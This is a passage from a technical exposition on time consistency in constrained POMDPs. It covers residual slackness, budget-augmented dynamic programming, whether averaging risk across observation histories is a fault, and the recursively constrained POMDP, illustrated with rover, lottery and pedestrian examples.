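Chong and colleagues question whether these examples violate Bellman's principle. They quote Eric Denardo's textbook version, which requires the remaining decisions to be optimal for the state that results from the first decision. They ask whether those decisions must be optimal for the *same* problem. A form of the principle still holds if the limit may change along the way.

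To find the right change, let $W(y)$ be the policy's slack at a state $y$, meaning the original limit minus the policy's expected cost from $y$ onward. The slack is negative if the policy exceeds the limit from there. Suppose the process starts at $x$ and the optimal policy can bring it to $y$ at time $t$. With $X_t$ for the state at time $t$, Chong and colleagues define

$$C_y(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(X_t) \mid X_t \neq y\big]\; \frac{P(X_t \neq y)}{P(X_t = y)}.$$

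The expectation is the average slack in the runs that are somewhere else at time $t$, and the fraction is the odds against being at $y$. The original problem, posed at $y$, would require a slack of at least 0. Chong and colleagues' theorem replaces this with a slack of at least $C_y(x)$ and shows that the old policy is optimal for the modified problem. They describe $C_y(x)$ as "residual slackness". A positive value makes the limit at $y$ stricter than the original, and a negative value makes it looser. The new limit is the old one minus $C_y(x)$:

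| Situation | Slack elsewhere | Odds against | $C_y(x)$ | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haviv's example, at $y$ | −0.075 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Rover, after "rocky" | 3 | 1 | −3 | 5 | 8 |
| Rover, after "not rocky" | −3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Lottery winner, 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 9 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Lottery winner, 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 999 | −99.9 | 0.3 | 100.2 |

The rover's rows use the same formula for histories and total costs. In Haviv's example, the limit at $y$ falls to 0.05, which rules out action $b$. For lottery winners, the new limit is above 1, so it restricts nothing. As a state becomes rarer, any slack elsewhere has a larger effect on $C_y(x)$. This is another form of the rarity bound from the previous section. Chong and colleagues' threshold of 1/11 for squandering is the winning probability $\varepsilon$ at which $C_y(x) = 0.1(1 - 1/\varepsilon)$ reaches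 −1. The earlier figure of 1/8 also includes the original 0.3.

The exchange argument proves the theorem with almost no changes. If another continuation from $y$ earned more reward and met the new limit, the agent could substitute it into the original policy. The total cost from $x$ would still be within budget, because the limit at $y$ is set to ensure this, and the total reward would be higher, which contradicts the original policy's optimality.

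Chong and colleagues instead use conditions on a Lagrange multiplier. Read literally, these conditions require the reward plus the multiplier times the slack to have the same long-run average in every chain the process can reach. No nonnegative multiplier can make these averages equal in Haviv's example, because chain 1 pays nothing and exceeds the limit, while chain 2 pays \$10 per step and stays within it. The theorem's conclusion still holds for the example, because the exchange argument does not need these conditions.

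However, residual slackness does not help an agent find its plan, because computing it requires the optimal policy's costs in all the other states, which the agent knows only after solving the whole problem. It also makes the decision at $y$ depend on states the process can no longer reach. Chong and colleagues quote a definition of time consistency by Alexander Shapiro that rules out any influence from scenarios the decision maker by then knows to be impossible. By that definition, changing the limit doesn't make the plan time consistent. The change only records how much the scenarios that did not happen have loosened or tightened the limit.

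### Making the budget part of the state

A planner can avoid this circularity by choosing the later limits at the same time as the actions. Instead of asking what is best at a belief $b$, it asks what is best at $b$ *with an expected cost of at most $r$ from now on*. Let $V(b,r)$ be the highest expected reward under that limit. The planner picks an action $a$ and, for every observation $o$ that might follow, a budget $r'(o)$ to hand on:

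$$V(b,r) = \max_{a,\; r'(\cdot)} \Big[ R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V\big(b_{a,o},\, r'(o)\big) \Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \qquad C(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, r'(o) \le r.$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The expected cost of this step plus the discounted average of the next budgets $r'(o)$ must not exceed the current budget. Some policy must be able to meet each next budget, so $r'(o)$ must be at least the lowest expected cost achievable from $b_{a,o}$.

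The recursion gives the value of the best plan because plans correspond to ways of dividing the budget. If each $r'(o)$ is set to an optimal plan's conditional cost after $o$, the recursive formula for cost guarantees that these budgets satisfy the constraint, so the recursion can do at least as well as that plan. Conversely, choosing any action and any division that satisfies the constraint, then following the best plan for each new belief and budget, gives a single plan with an expected cost of at most $r$. The recursion therefore can't do better than the best plan.

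This method comes from work on fully observed problems, but it also applies to POMDPs if we treat the belief as the state. In *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (2006), Piunovskiy credits the idea of choosing a new threshold for each possible next state to Chen and Blankenship's *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (2004). Chen and Blankenship also prove that the equations have exactly one solution for discounted problems with no final step.

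Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, enlarged the state differently. In their method, as described in Piunovskiy's later paper, the planner tracks the probability distribution over states and one remaining expected budget, then chooses the probability of each action in each state. It does not have to divide the budget between outcomes because it never conditions on which outcome occurred.

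For the rover, the recursion takes only a few lines. After "rocky", any budget from 2 up to 8 pays only for the other cave, which earns nothing, while a budget of 8 or more pays for cave A, which earns 12. After "not rocky", a budget of 2 is already enough for cave A. At the start, approaching is free, so the two budgets handed on must average at most 5:

| Budget after "rocky" | Budget after "not rocky" | Cave after "rocky" | Expected reward |
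|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Other | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | Other | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | A | 12 |

The last row is the only division of the budget that allows cave A after both reports. Stochastic self-destruction is therefore an uneven division that gives more to the history in which danger is likely. With an even division, the rover would earn 6 at the caves, so it takes the bypass instead. The recursively constrained POMDP, a later formulation, requires the even division.

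The recursion picks one action each time. To cover randomized policies, the planner also chooses probabilities over combinations of an action and a division, and applies the limit to their average. The rover can then earn $2(r-2)$ after "rocky" for any budget $r$ between 2 and 8, so each extra unit of budget adds 2 units of reward. After "not rocky", budget above 2 adds no reward. The planner therefore moves all the spare budget to "rocky". With a starting budget of 4, this gives 6 after "rocky" and 2 after "not rocky", the same conditional costs as the coin-tossing policy of the previous section. The rate of 2 units of reward per unit of budget is that policy's Lagrange multiplier.

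### A consistent plan can still be dangerous

When the state includes the budget, the rover can replan any number of times. After "rocky", it solves the problem for a belief of 0.8 and a budget of 8 instead of 5, and again chooses cave A. The plan is now time consistent, but the rover still drives where there are probably rocks.

Ho and colleagues attribute self-destruction to the failure of optimal substructure. That failure cannot be the whole cause, because the enlarged problem has optimal substructure and the same optimal policy. The dangerous action comes from letting one history's low cost offset another's high cost. Optimal substructure fails when a planner allows this offsetting but leaves it out of the state.

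For the lottery, this kind of recursion, solved correctly, gives the same plan as before, which is to squander after a win. Chow and Pavone apply it and mistakenly report that the consistent optimum is to save whether one wins or loses, with a satisfaction of 12. Their constraint requires the two thresholds to satisfy $0.1\,r'(\text{win}) + 0.9\,r'(\text{lose}) \le 0.3$. Thresholds of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss use only 0.28, and they let the winner squander, for a satisfaction of 14.

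The remaining budget changes differently under a limit on average cost than under a strict limit. Piunovskiy studies a strict limit on the actual total cost of every run, where the planner calculates the remaining budget by subtracting the last step's cost and rescaling for discounting. Under an expected-cost limit, the planner decides what the budget will be after each observation. Chen and Blankenship accordingly find that their equations for expected costs differ significantly from those for worst-case limits and from standard dynamic programming.

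The recursion also works for some measures of cost other than the expectation. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) proves a version for problems with a fixed number of steps and a broad family of time-consistent risk measures, which includes the plain expectation. A measure is time consistent if, whenever two plans cost the same up to some later time and one is less risky from then on in every case, that plan also counts as less risky now. Since the expectation meets this condition, the rover's problem comes from the fixed limit of 5 rather than from how it measures cost. An average can stay within that limit even when some of the costs being averaged exceed it.

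The variance of the cost fails the test. In an example from Chow and Pavone's paper on time consistency, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy always incurs 10 more, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. Another policy incurs 20 more after a cost of 0 and 10 more after a cost of 10, so the total is always 20 and its variance is zero. If the limit on variance is below 25, the decision maker has to choose the second policy and deliberately incur an extra cost of 10 whenever the first step costs 0.

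Adding the budget to the state makes the problem much harder to solve. *A Uniform-grid Discretization Algorithm for Stochastic Control with Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) approximates the thresholds on a grid because they vary continuously even when there are finitely many states and actions. A POMDP planner already has to handle a continuous space of beliefs, and it must now add a budget to each belief and choose a separate new budget for every possible observation.

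### Budget changes that average to zero

*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) studies fully observed problems with a limit on the expected value of some function of the final state. Decision rules that use only the current state can be optimal for such a problem, but they depend implicitly on the starting state and the starting limit. They therefore need not be optimal when the problem is posed again from a later state.

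Carpentier and colleagues fix this by adding one number, $z$, to the state for each constraint. It starts at the original limit, and at every step the planner chooses how much it will change under each possible outcome. These changes must average to zero at each step, and the constrained quantity must be at most $z$ at the end of every run. They prove that this new problem has the same solutions as the original. If the random disturbances are independent from step to step and take finitely many values, dynamic programming solves it and the resulting plan is time consistent.

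For the rover, the final quantity is the damage, and $z$ starts at 5. After "rocky" it rises by 3 to 8, and after "not rocky" it falls by 3 to 2. When the rover drives into cave A and finds out whether there are rocks, $z$ changes again. From 8, it rises to 10 if there are rocks and falls to 0 if there are none, and the average change is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-8) = 0.$$

From 2, $z$ also moves to 10 or 0. In every run, the final $z$ equals the actual damage. A limit on the average is thus equivalent to a limit on every run that rises after bad news and falls after good news. Carpentier and colleagues interpret each change in $z$ as the change in the expected final quantity when information arrives. Chow and Pavone derive a similar rule, in which the new budget is the old one plus the change in the policy's expected cost. After "rocky", this gives $5 + (8 - 5) = 8$.

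Keeping the Lagrange multiplier instead of the budget does not make replanning safe. Carpentier and colleagues note that a multiplier chosen at the start depends on the starting state and limit, so a plan computed later with the same multiplier may not meet the limit from there. With a starting budget of 5, the rover can use a multiplier of zero, because its unconstrained plan has an expected cost of exactly 5. If it replans after "rocky" with the same multiplier, it enters cave A at an expected cost of 8. To use the full limit of 5 at that point, it would need a multiplier of 2 and a coin toss.

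Posing the original problem again can also leave an agent with no feasible plan. Carpentier and colleagues illustrate their method with a dam whose operator sells hydroelectric power over twelve periods. The dam holds up to 20 units of water, starts with 10, and must end with at least 10 with a probability of 90%. Inflow is random, between 0 and 4 units per period. If the dam is empty with two periods left, it can gain at most 8 units, so it is certain to miss the target. The original plan can still satisfy the 90% requirement if such histories are rare enough, but no policy can satisfy it if the operator applies it again at that point.

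## Whether offsetting danger across histories is a fault

Critics of the constrained POMDP see the rover's drive into cave A after a report of rocks as a failure of the limit, but the average cost was at most 5, as the engineer asked.

### The argument that the policy defeats its limit

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A safety limit should apply to the situation the agent knows it is in.
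2. After "rocky", the rover knows that cave A has an expected cost of 8, which is over its limit of 5.
3. It could enter the other cave instead, at an expected cost of 2.
4. So a policy that sends the rover into cave A defeats the purpose of the limit.

The costs of 8 and 2 come from the example, so the dispute is over the opening premise about what a safety limit is for.

Ho and colleagues accept the premise for safety-critical uses. They report that the rover's behavior is acceptable under the constrained POMDP framework because a "rocky" report was unlikely in the first place. But in their own example, the rover gets that report half the time. In their benchmarks, policies from a near-optimal solver exceeded the starting budget in 36% to 75% of runs, so rarity can't justify such behavior in general. They conclude only that their alternative "can be more desirable for some applications".

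In *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees*, Ho's co-authors at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory blame the way engineers write the limit, citing a "mismatch between operational requirements and constraint formulation" (Rossi, Feather and colleagues, 2023). One typical requirement on their poster is to collect as many good samples as possible while keeping the probability of hardware failure below 0.00001. If that limit applies only at the start, it allows a plan under which the hardware is certain to fail after some set of observations, provided that the set has a probability below 0.00001 and the rover is otherwise safe. Whoever wrote the requirement probably didn't mean to allow that. In a follow-up poster with the same title, Rossi, Pinto and colleagues (2025) again criticize the "pathological behavior" and describe a safety advisor that would steer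 a human operator away from bad actions.

Gan and Mandal argue that in many settings the rest of a run should meet the same requirements as a run that starts afresh. One example is a robot that reaches a crowded area or a narrow passage near people, where it isn't enough that the collision risk was low on average at deployment. This supports the premise well, because the people in the passage are at risk now. Their other example, an online service that is about to become congested, supports it less clearly. Operators of such services often work with an error budget, which allows a certain amount of failure over some period, so a week with few failures can offset a bad day. This is also a form of pooling, but only of failures that actually happened.

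Haviv's objection in *On constrained Markov decision processes* is different, because averaging makes the agent in his example too careful. According to Chong and colleagues, he thinks the action with the higher reward is intuitively right and the form of the constraint is at fault. If branches the agent can't reach should not affect its decision, the rover has to be more careful, while Haviv's agent can be less careful. Haviv therefore supports the critics' premise, though his objection isn't about danger.

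### What the average buys

The case for offsetting rests on the fact that an average budget weighs cost against reward at the same rate after every history. If a rule makes the agent more careful after one history and less careful after another than that rate would, the agent gives up reward it could have had for the same average harm. For example, if the rover's expected cost has to stay within 5 after every report, it takes the bypass, which earns 10 instead of 12. The bypass also has an expected cost of 5, so the stricter rule loses reward without reducing average damage.

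Over many runs, the actual total damage also comes close to the expected total, which is what the budget limits. A hundred rovers that always enter cave A do 500 units of damage on average. If their runs are independent, the standard deviation is 50, a tenth of that average.

Rare dangers average out much more slowly. In the earlier example, the budget is 1, ordinary runs cost 0.5, and one run in a hundred costs 50.5, so the expected total for a batch of 100 runs is 100. About 37% of batches contain no bad run and cost only 50, but about 26% contain two or more and cost at least 150. The operator needs about 10,000 runs to bring the standard deviation down to 5% of the total. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but a dust storm can give every rover in a fleet the same bad history at once.

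The promise also depends on knowing how rare the bad history is. If it really occurs twice in a hundred runs, the average cost is

$$0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 50.5 = 1.5,$$

half as much again as the budget. A cap of 1 after every history would have kept the average near 0.5 whichever frequency was right. This is awkward for offsetting, because engineers tend to have the least data about rare histories, and those are the ones where the permitted cost depends most on the estimate.

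Another defense is that the owner accepted the whole policy in advance, including what the rover would do after each report, so a complaint after "rocky" sounds like a gambler's complaint after losing. But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the rover can still choose a cave. The advance choice explains why an owner might want the rover to stick to its plan, but not how the limit protects anything once the danger is known.

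### Limits on what the agent controls

Chong and colleagues argue that constraints should apply only to things the decision maker controls, and so only to the consequences of decisions. In their lottery example, they would apply the 30% limit on time spent broke separately to each of the four groups of states that a decision can lead to. A winner then can't squander the money, and a loser can't buy the yacht. Luck can still affect which choices are allowed. In a second version of the example, a winner can buy a yacht and stay within the limit, but a loser can't.

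After "rocky", the rover controls which cave it enters but not which report it received. The cost of 2 after "not rocky" isn't a consequence of the rover's choice of cave, so by this principle that cost shouldn't count, and the limit of 5 rules out cave A. At the start, the rover also controls whether to approach the caves. Both reports are possible consequences of approaching, so it is appropriate to judge that decision by the average over both. The principle therefore leads to a separate limit for each decision, and a limit on the average at the start can't replace the later limits.

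Control also explains why critics who object to averaging over reports can accept averaging over hidden states. After "not rocky", the expected cost of 2 is an average of a likely 0 and an unlikely 10, so runs with cost 0 offset runs with cost 10 here too. But the rover can't tell these runs apart and so can't act differently in them, whereas it can choose a different action after each report.

The principle can let the agent exceed the original limit. In Haviv's example, Chong and colleagues exempt the group of states where the agent can do nothing, and the agent then spends 15% of its time in bad states on average, above the original limit of 12.5%. If the operator promised a regulator 12.5%, it has broken that promise. The principle also leaves it unclear how to treat harm that the agent could have avoided earlier. For example, a robot may choose to drive into a narrow passage and then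 find that every way out endangers someone. Gan and Mandal avoid this problem by applying the limit to every situation the policy can reach, which forbids the robot to enter the passage.

### Worn wheels, injured people and lost missions

Offsetting is easiest to defend for wear on a fleet. If one company owns a hundred rovers and buys all the spare wheels, it cares about the total number it uses, so a wheel saved on one trip makes up for a wheel lost on another. The company has no reason to prefer the bypass, which wears out as many wheels and earns less.

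Whether fuel use can be offset across histories depends on where the fuel comes from. Rovers that refuel from a shared depot can pool their consumption, as with wheels. But a rover with 5 units in its tank can't burn 8, even if it would have needed only 2 after a different report, because it can't use fuel saved in a run that didn't happen.

The same arithmetic looks different when people can get hurt. Suppose the caves are alleys and the rocks are a pedestrian. Driving past the pedestrian has a 1% chance of causing an injury, and the limit is 5 injuries per 1,000 trips. A robot that always takes alley A meets this limit exactly. Of the 5 injuries, 4 happen after its sensor has reported someone in the alley and 1 after it has reported nobody. The bypass, which the robot would take if the limit applied after every report, also causes 5 injuries per 1,000 trips.

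The robot injures the same number of people either way. Anyone who prefers the bypass on safety grounds must believe it is worse to drive toward a person the sensor has reported, when a safer alley is open, than to cause the same number of injuries without warning. Someone who only wants fewer injuries should lower the limit instead. At a limit of 2 per 1,000, the robot has to heed its sensor under either rule.

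Economists and philosophers have long disputed a similar question, whether to judge a risky policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or by how people end up (the *ex post* view). *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) gives a well-known argument for giving weight to prospects. If two people have equal claims to something that only one of them can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than just handing it to one of them, although only one of them gets it either way.

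Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that giving everyone better prospects is sometimes not enough to justify a choice. They start from a US task force's 2009 recommendation against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have helped those with undiagnosed cancer. In their simplified version, a stranger named Teresa can give two children one of two medicines to prevent blindness. One medicine leaves both children with considerably impaired sight, a utility of 0.8 each. The other leaves one child, determined by chance, with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child's expected utility is 0.825 with the second medicine, so it gives both better prospects.

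But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, so if she knew which child would lose, she would choose the first medicine. This is true whichever child it is, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine even without knowing. A guardian for each child would have agreed to the gamble, but this doesn't justify it, because the losing child's guardian would have agreed only because they didn't know who would lose.

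This bears on the defense that people accepted the policy in advance. The residents near the alleys may all have agreed to an average of 5 injuries per 1,000 trips when nobody knew who would be standing where. Once the sensor reports a pedestrian, the robot has information that the residents lacked when they agreed, and the person in the alley gains nothing from the lower risk on other trips. The philosopher Johann Frick defends an ex ante view, but he also requires each act within a risky procedure to be justifiable when it is performed, which would count against the robot too. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* goes further and argues that contractualists, who hold that an action must be justifiable to each person, should judge risks ex post.

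None of this gives the rover's owner a reason to worry about damage to its wheels. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, or when full information would not always favor the same option. Both exceptions fit the rover. Its owner bears all the damage and, knowing where the rocks were, would choose cave A if it was clear and might well choose the bypass if it was not.

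It is harder to say whether offsetting is a fault when the loss is irreversible. Rossi and colleagues' 2023 poster also includes a requirement to keep the probability of a battery undervoltage below 0.0001. If the battery is safe in ordinary conditions, a plan can meet this limit and still accept a risk of almost 10% in a dust storm that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A mission happens only once, so no later runs can make up for the loss. That alone does not make the plan faulty, because spreading the same total risk evenly over all conditions would be just as likely to lose the rover.

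The more serious problem is that there may be no way to say how much reward would justify losing the rover. If the mission leaves part of its risk allowance unused, the best plan would accept a risk of several percent in the storm for one extra photograph. Applying the limit after every history would keep the risk below 0.0001 in the storm too. An engineer could instead subtract a penalty for losing the rover from the reward, but the poster's objection is that someone then has to set the penalty by hand.

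### Moving the start of the episode

Whether the rover may enter cave A also depends on when its episode begins. If an engineer starts the planner just after the report "rocky", with the usual budget of 5, the average covers only that report, as it does when the rover replans, and the limit rules out cave A. If the planner had started ten minutes earlier, the rover could be in the same place with the same belief and be allowed to enter.

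Moving the start back can loosen the limit. With a budget of 2, the rover has to heed its sensor. Now suppose that the operator cancels 60% of planned trips before departure, at no cost. If the episode begins when the operator plans the trip, each cancelled trip counts as a run with zero cost, and the trips that go ahead can have an average cost of

$$\frac{2}{0.4} = 5.$$

This is just enough for the rover to enter cave A whatever the sensor reports. The rover now takes more risk because of trips that never happened, and an operator could cause this just by redefining when a trip begins.

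One answer is that the starting point for averaging isn't arbitrary if it matches a real accounting period. A company that buys wheels once a year can sensibly average their cost over all the trips it planned that year. This works when the company bears the cost itself, but a pedestrian who could be hurt has no reason to care when the company's accounting period began.

Even when rules apply after every history, what the agent may do can still depend on where it started. In an example from Gan and Mandal, two starting states both lead to a third state, where the agent can either earn 1 at a cost of 1 or do nothing. The limit on future cost is 0 at one starting state and 1 at the other two states. An agent that started in the state with the limit of 0 must do nothing when it reaches the third state, while an agent that starts in the third state can take the reward. The recursively constrained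 POMDP also depends on the start, because it subtracts the expected costs charged since then from the budget. A rover that has used 4 of its 5 units has 1 left, but if the engineer restarts the planner, it has 5 again.

Without discounting, an earlier start can only tighten the limit under both of these rules, because it adds costs and limits from the path the agent took. An earlier start can also loosen the limit under a budget that applies only at the start, because it adds histories that did not occur.

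## The recursively constrained POMDP

To apply a budget after every history, a planner has to track how much the agent has already used. If the rover got a fresh limit of 5 on future cost at each decision, it could use more than 5 in total on some runs. The *recursively constrained POMDP* (RC-POMDP), which Ho and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, instead subtracts what the agent has used from the budget and limits future cost to what remains. It has the same states, actions, observations, rewards, costs and starting budget as a constrained POMDP.

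### Charging each action at its expected cost

The agent may never learn what an action really cost, so the RC-POMDP charges the cost that the agent expected when it acted. The *charged cost* of a history is

$$W(h_t) = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\tau}\, C(b_\tau, a_\tau),$$

where $b_\tau$ is the belief just before action $a_\tau$. A policy $\pi$ is *admissible* if

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C^{\pi}(b_t) \le \hat{c}$$

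after every history $h_t$ that it can reach. The second term is the conditional cost from time $t$ onward, discounted back to the start. Policies here may depend on the whole history, so $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ means the expected cost of whatever $\pi$ does after $h_t$. At the start $W$ is zero and the condition is the old starting budget, which every admissible policy therefore meets.

The condition is easier to use from the agent's current position. Subtracting $W$ from the starting budget and undoing the discount gives the *remaining budget*,

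$$d(h_t) = \gamma^{-t}\big(\hat{c} - W(h_t)\big),$$

and the condition becomes $V_C^{\pi}(b_t) \le d(h_t)$. The agent can update this number one step at a time:

$$d(h_0) = \hat{c}, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

With a budget of 5, the rover still has 5 left after either report, because approaching the caves uses none of it. That rules out cave A after "rocky", and the best admissible policy is the bypass.

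Dividing by $\gamma$ makes unspent budget grow, because a later cost counts for less. An example that Kim and colleagues use for another purpose shows this. An agent gets one chance to take an action that costs 1. The action earns 1 if the world is still in its initial state. At each step the world leaves that state with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't notice the change. With a budget of 0.95 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent may not act at once. If it waits one step, its remaining budget is $0.95/0.9 \approx 1.06$ and it may act, for a discounted expected reward of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. So an agent can sometimes make a forbidden action admissible just by waiting. That is reasonable if the cost is money, but an injury is no less serious for happening a step later, so a designer who limits injuries should keep $\gamma$ at or very near 1.

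### The same budget after every observation

The update for $d$ does not depend on the observation, so the agent continues with the same remaining budget whatever it observes. This is the even division from the earlier recursion, with every $r'(o)$ equal to $(r - C(b,a))/\gamma$. A low expected cost after one observation therefore cannot offset a high expected cost after another.

Ho and colleagues made the update a requirement in the RC-POMDP, but Kim and colleagues had already used it as a shortcut in a solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs. They took it from Piunovskiy and Mao. When their solver plans ahead, it divides the budget among observations in proportion to their probability, so the conditional budget is the same after each one. Kim and colleagues write that the planner ideally would not limit each observation this way, but that without the limit the number of combinations to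 check explodes.

When Kim and colleagues' agent randomizes between two plans, it resets its remaining budget to the expected cost of the selected plan. The new budget can be higher than the old one, as long as the average over both outcomes is unchanged. In an RC-POMDP, the agent gets no extra budget from its own randomization.

### How many steps the limit covers

Ho and colleagues call a policy *$k$-admissible* if it meets the condition after every reachable history of length 0 to $k-1$. When $k = 1$, the condition applies only to the empty history, so the problem is an ordinary constrained POMDP. When $k = \infty$, it applies to every reachable history, which is what "admissible" means without a number. Rewards and costs accumulate to the end of the task under any $k$, and the parameter only sets how long the planner keeps checking the limit.

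With a budget of 4, each of the first three values of $k$ gives the rover a different optimal policy:

| $k$ | Last point at which the limit applies | Chance of entering cave A after "rocky" | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the rover does anything | 2/3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | After the sensor report | 1/3 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 or more | After the rover has entered a cave | 0 | 6 | 2 |

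The first row is the coin-tossing policy found earlier. With $k = 2$, the conditional cost after "rocky" can be at most 4. If the rover enters cave A with probability $q$, that cost is $2 + 6q$, so $q$ can be at most 1/3 and the expected reward is $6 + 6/3 = 8$. One unit of the starting budget goes unused. The rover can't use it after "not rocky" because it already makes the better choice there, and it can't mix in the bypass because that would immediately bring the charged cost to 5.

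With $k = 3$, the limit also applies to the history in which the coin has landed and the rover has entered cave A. The charged cost there is 8, which exceeds the budget no matter how unlikely the coin makes that history. The rover must therefore take the other cave after every "rocky" report. Larger values of $k$ change nothing here because the task ends after two decisions.

With $k = 2$, the rover would still drive onto reported rocks after one "rocky" report in three, even though the limit applies right after the report.

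### Why the best admissible policy needs no coin

Ho and colleagues prove that if an RC-POMDP with $k = \infty$ has any admissible policy, at least one of its optimal policies is deterministic. A problem with only a starting budget may need a randomized policy for optimal performance.

The proof starts from an optimal policy that randomizes its action after some history $h_t$. It splits this policy into several, one for each action the original might take at $h_t$. Each new policy always takes its assigned action at $h_t$ and matches the original everywhere else. The main step is to show that all the new policies are admissible.

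Suppose one of them, $\pi_j$, broke the limit at some history later than $h_t$. That history contains the action $\pi_j takes at $h_t$. The original policy also reaches that history when the coin selects this action, and it behaves as $\pi_j$ does from there on. The original policy would then break the limit too, which is impossible because it is admissible.

Now suppose that $\pi_j$ broke the limit at $h_t$ itself. Its conditional cost there is the expected cost of its action plus the discounted average of the conditional costs at the next histories. If each of those were within the new remaining budget, the total would be at most

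$$C(b_t,a_t) + \gamma \cdot \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma} = d(h_t),$$

which is within the limit. So $\pi_j$ would have to break the limit at one of the next histories as well, and the previous paragraph rules that out. The same averaging shows that the histories before $h_t$ also stay within the limit.

All the separate policies are therefore admissible. At $h_t$, the original policy's expected reward is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them earns at least that much. Replacing the original policy with that one removes the randomization at $h_t$ without losing reward. The proof repeats this step for every history at which the policy randomizes.

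The argument works only if the limit also applies at the *next* history each time, so it fails for finite $k$. With $k = 2$ and a budget of 4, the last point the planner checks is the rover's coin toss after "rocky", so it does not check the next step, where the rover exceeds the budget. The best deterministic policy under that rule earns 6, while the randomized policy earns 8.

### A cap on every history

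Ho and colleagues describe the RC-POMDP as a balance between a limit on the average and a limit on the worst case, in which an agent exceeds its budget only because it is uncertain about the state. Their definitions imply a more exact statement, which they don't give but which takes only a few lines to derive. For $k = \infty$ and $\gamma < 1$, a policy is admissible exactly when

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(b_t, a_t) \le \hat{c}$$

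along every infinite history that it can reach, meaning every one whose finite beginnings all have positive probability.

Suppose first that the policy is admissible. Costs are never negative, so the condition at $h_t$ implies that $W(h_t) \le \hat{c}$ at every step of an infinite history. As $t$ grows, $W(h_t)$ rises toward the infinite sum, so the sum can't exceed $\hat{c}$ either.

For the other direction, suppose the sum is at most $\hat{c}$ along every reachable infinite history, and let $h_t$ be any reachable history. The quantity $W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ is the average of the infinite sum over all possible continuations of $h_t$. Each of these sums is at most $\hat{c}$, so their average is too, and the policy meets the condition at $h_t$.

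A starting budget limits the cost averaged over hidden states, observations and the agent's random choices of action. The sum averages only over hidden states, inside $C(b_t,a_t)$. Each sequence of actions and observations therefore has to stay within the budget by itself, and that sequence includes any actions the agent chose at random.

It also makes admissibility easy to check, because a policy is admissible exactly when its remaining budget $d$ never falls below zero. Ho and colleagues count a run in their experiments as a violation when $d$ becomes negative. If a policy breaks the limit after some history, its average total cost from there is over the budget, so $d$ must fall below zero in at least some continuations, and a large enough number of long runs will include one of them. The experiments stop each run after 20 steps, so they could miss later violations.

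How strict the rule is depends on how much the agent observes. If the agent sees the state perfectly, $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the actual cost, and the rule caps the actual total cost of every run. If its observations tell it nothing, a fixed sequence of actions has the same charged cost on every run, and the RC-POMDP allows the sequence whenever that cost is within the starting budget.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use the same accounting for the fully observed case in *Sauté RL*. They point out that when costs are never negative, a limit on the total is equivalent to a limit on every partial sum, since a run that goes over can never come back under. Their agent updates its budget with actual costs and must keep it at or above zero with probability one. If we treat the belief as the state and $C(b,a)$ as the cost, the RC-POMDP is a problem of this kind. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026),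 on learning safe behavior from recorded data, presents the *Sauté RL* update as the simplest way to track a budget.

### When a better sensor lowers the reward

Extra information can make an agent do worse in an RC-POMDP, unlike in an ordinary POMDP, where the agent can always ignore it. Suppose the rover has a budget of 5 and a broken sensor that is right half the time. Its belief stays at 0.5 after either report, so entering cave A always has an expected cost of 5, which is admissible, and the rover earns 12. With the 80% accurate sensor, entering cave A after "rocky" breaks the limit, and the best admissible plan is the bypass, which earns 10.

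The rover can't avoid the limit by ignoring the report, because the limit applies to the belief that the report implies. But if the rover could approach the caves with the sensor switched off, the optimal RC-POMDP policy would do so.

Driving toward a reported pedestrian may be worse than driving toward an unreported one, but that gives a designer no reason to want a robot that avoids looking. A designer who uses an RC-POMDP should therefore make the important observations automatic, so that the agent can't choose to skip them.

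### Planning with the belief and the remaining budget

The actions an agent may take depend on its remaining budget as well as its belief. Suppose each sensor reading costs 1. A rover that has taken no readings has a belief of 0.5 and a budget of 5, so it may enter cave A. After a reading of "rocky" and then one of "not rocky", its belief is 0.5 again, but it has only 3 left, so it may not enter.

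Ho and colleagues therefore plan over pairs $(b, d)$ of belief and remaining budget. The current pair, the action and the observation determine the next pair, so the agent does not need the rest of its history. Histories that lead to the same pair have the same admissible continuations and the same best continuation. As in the earlier recursion, replanning is then harmless as long as the agent uses the updated $d$ and does not reset the budget to $\hat{c}$.

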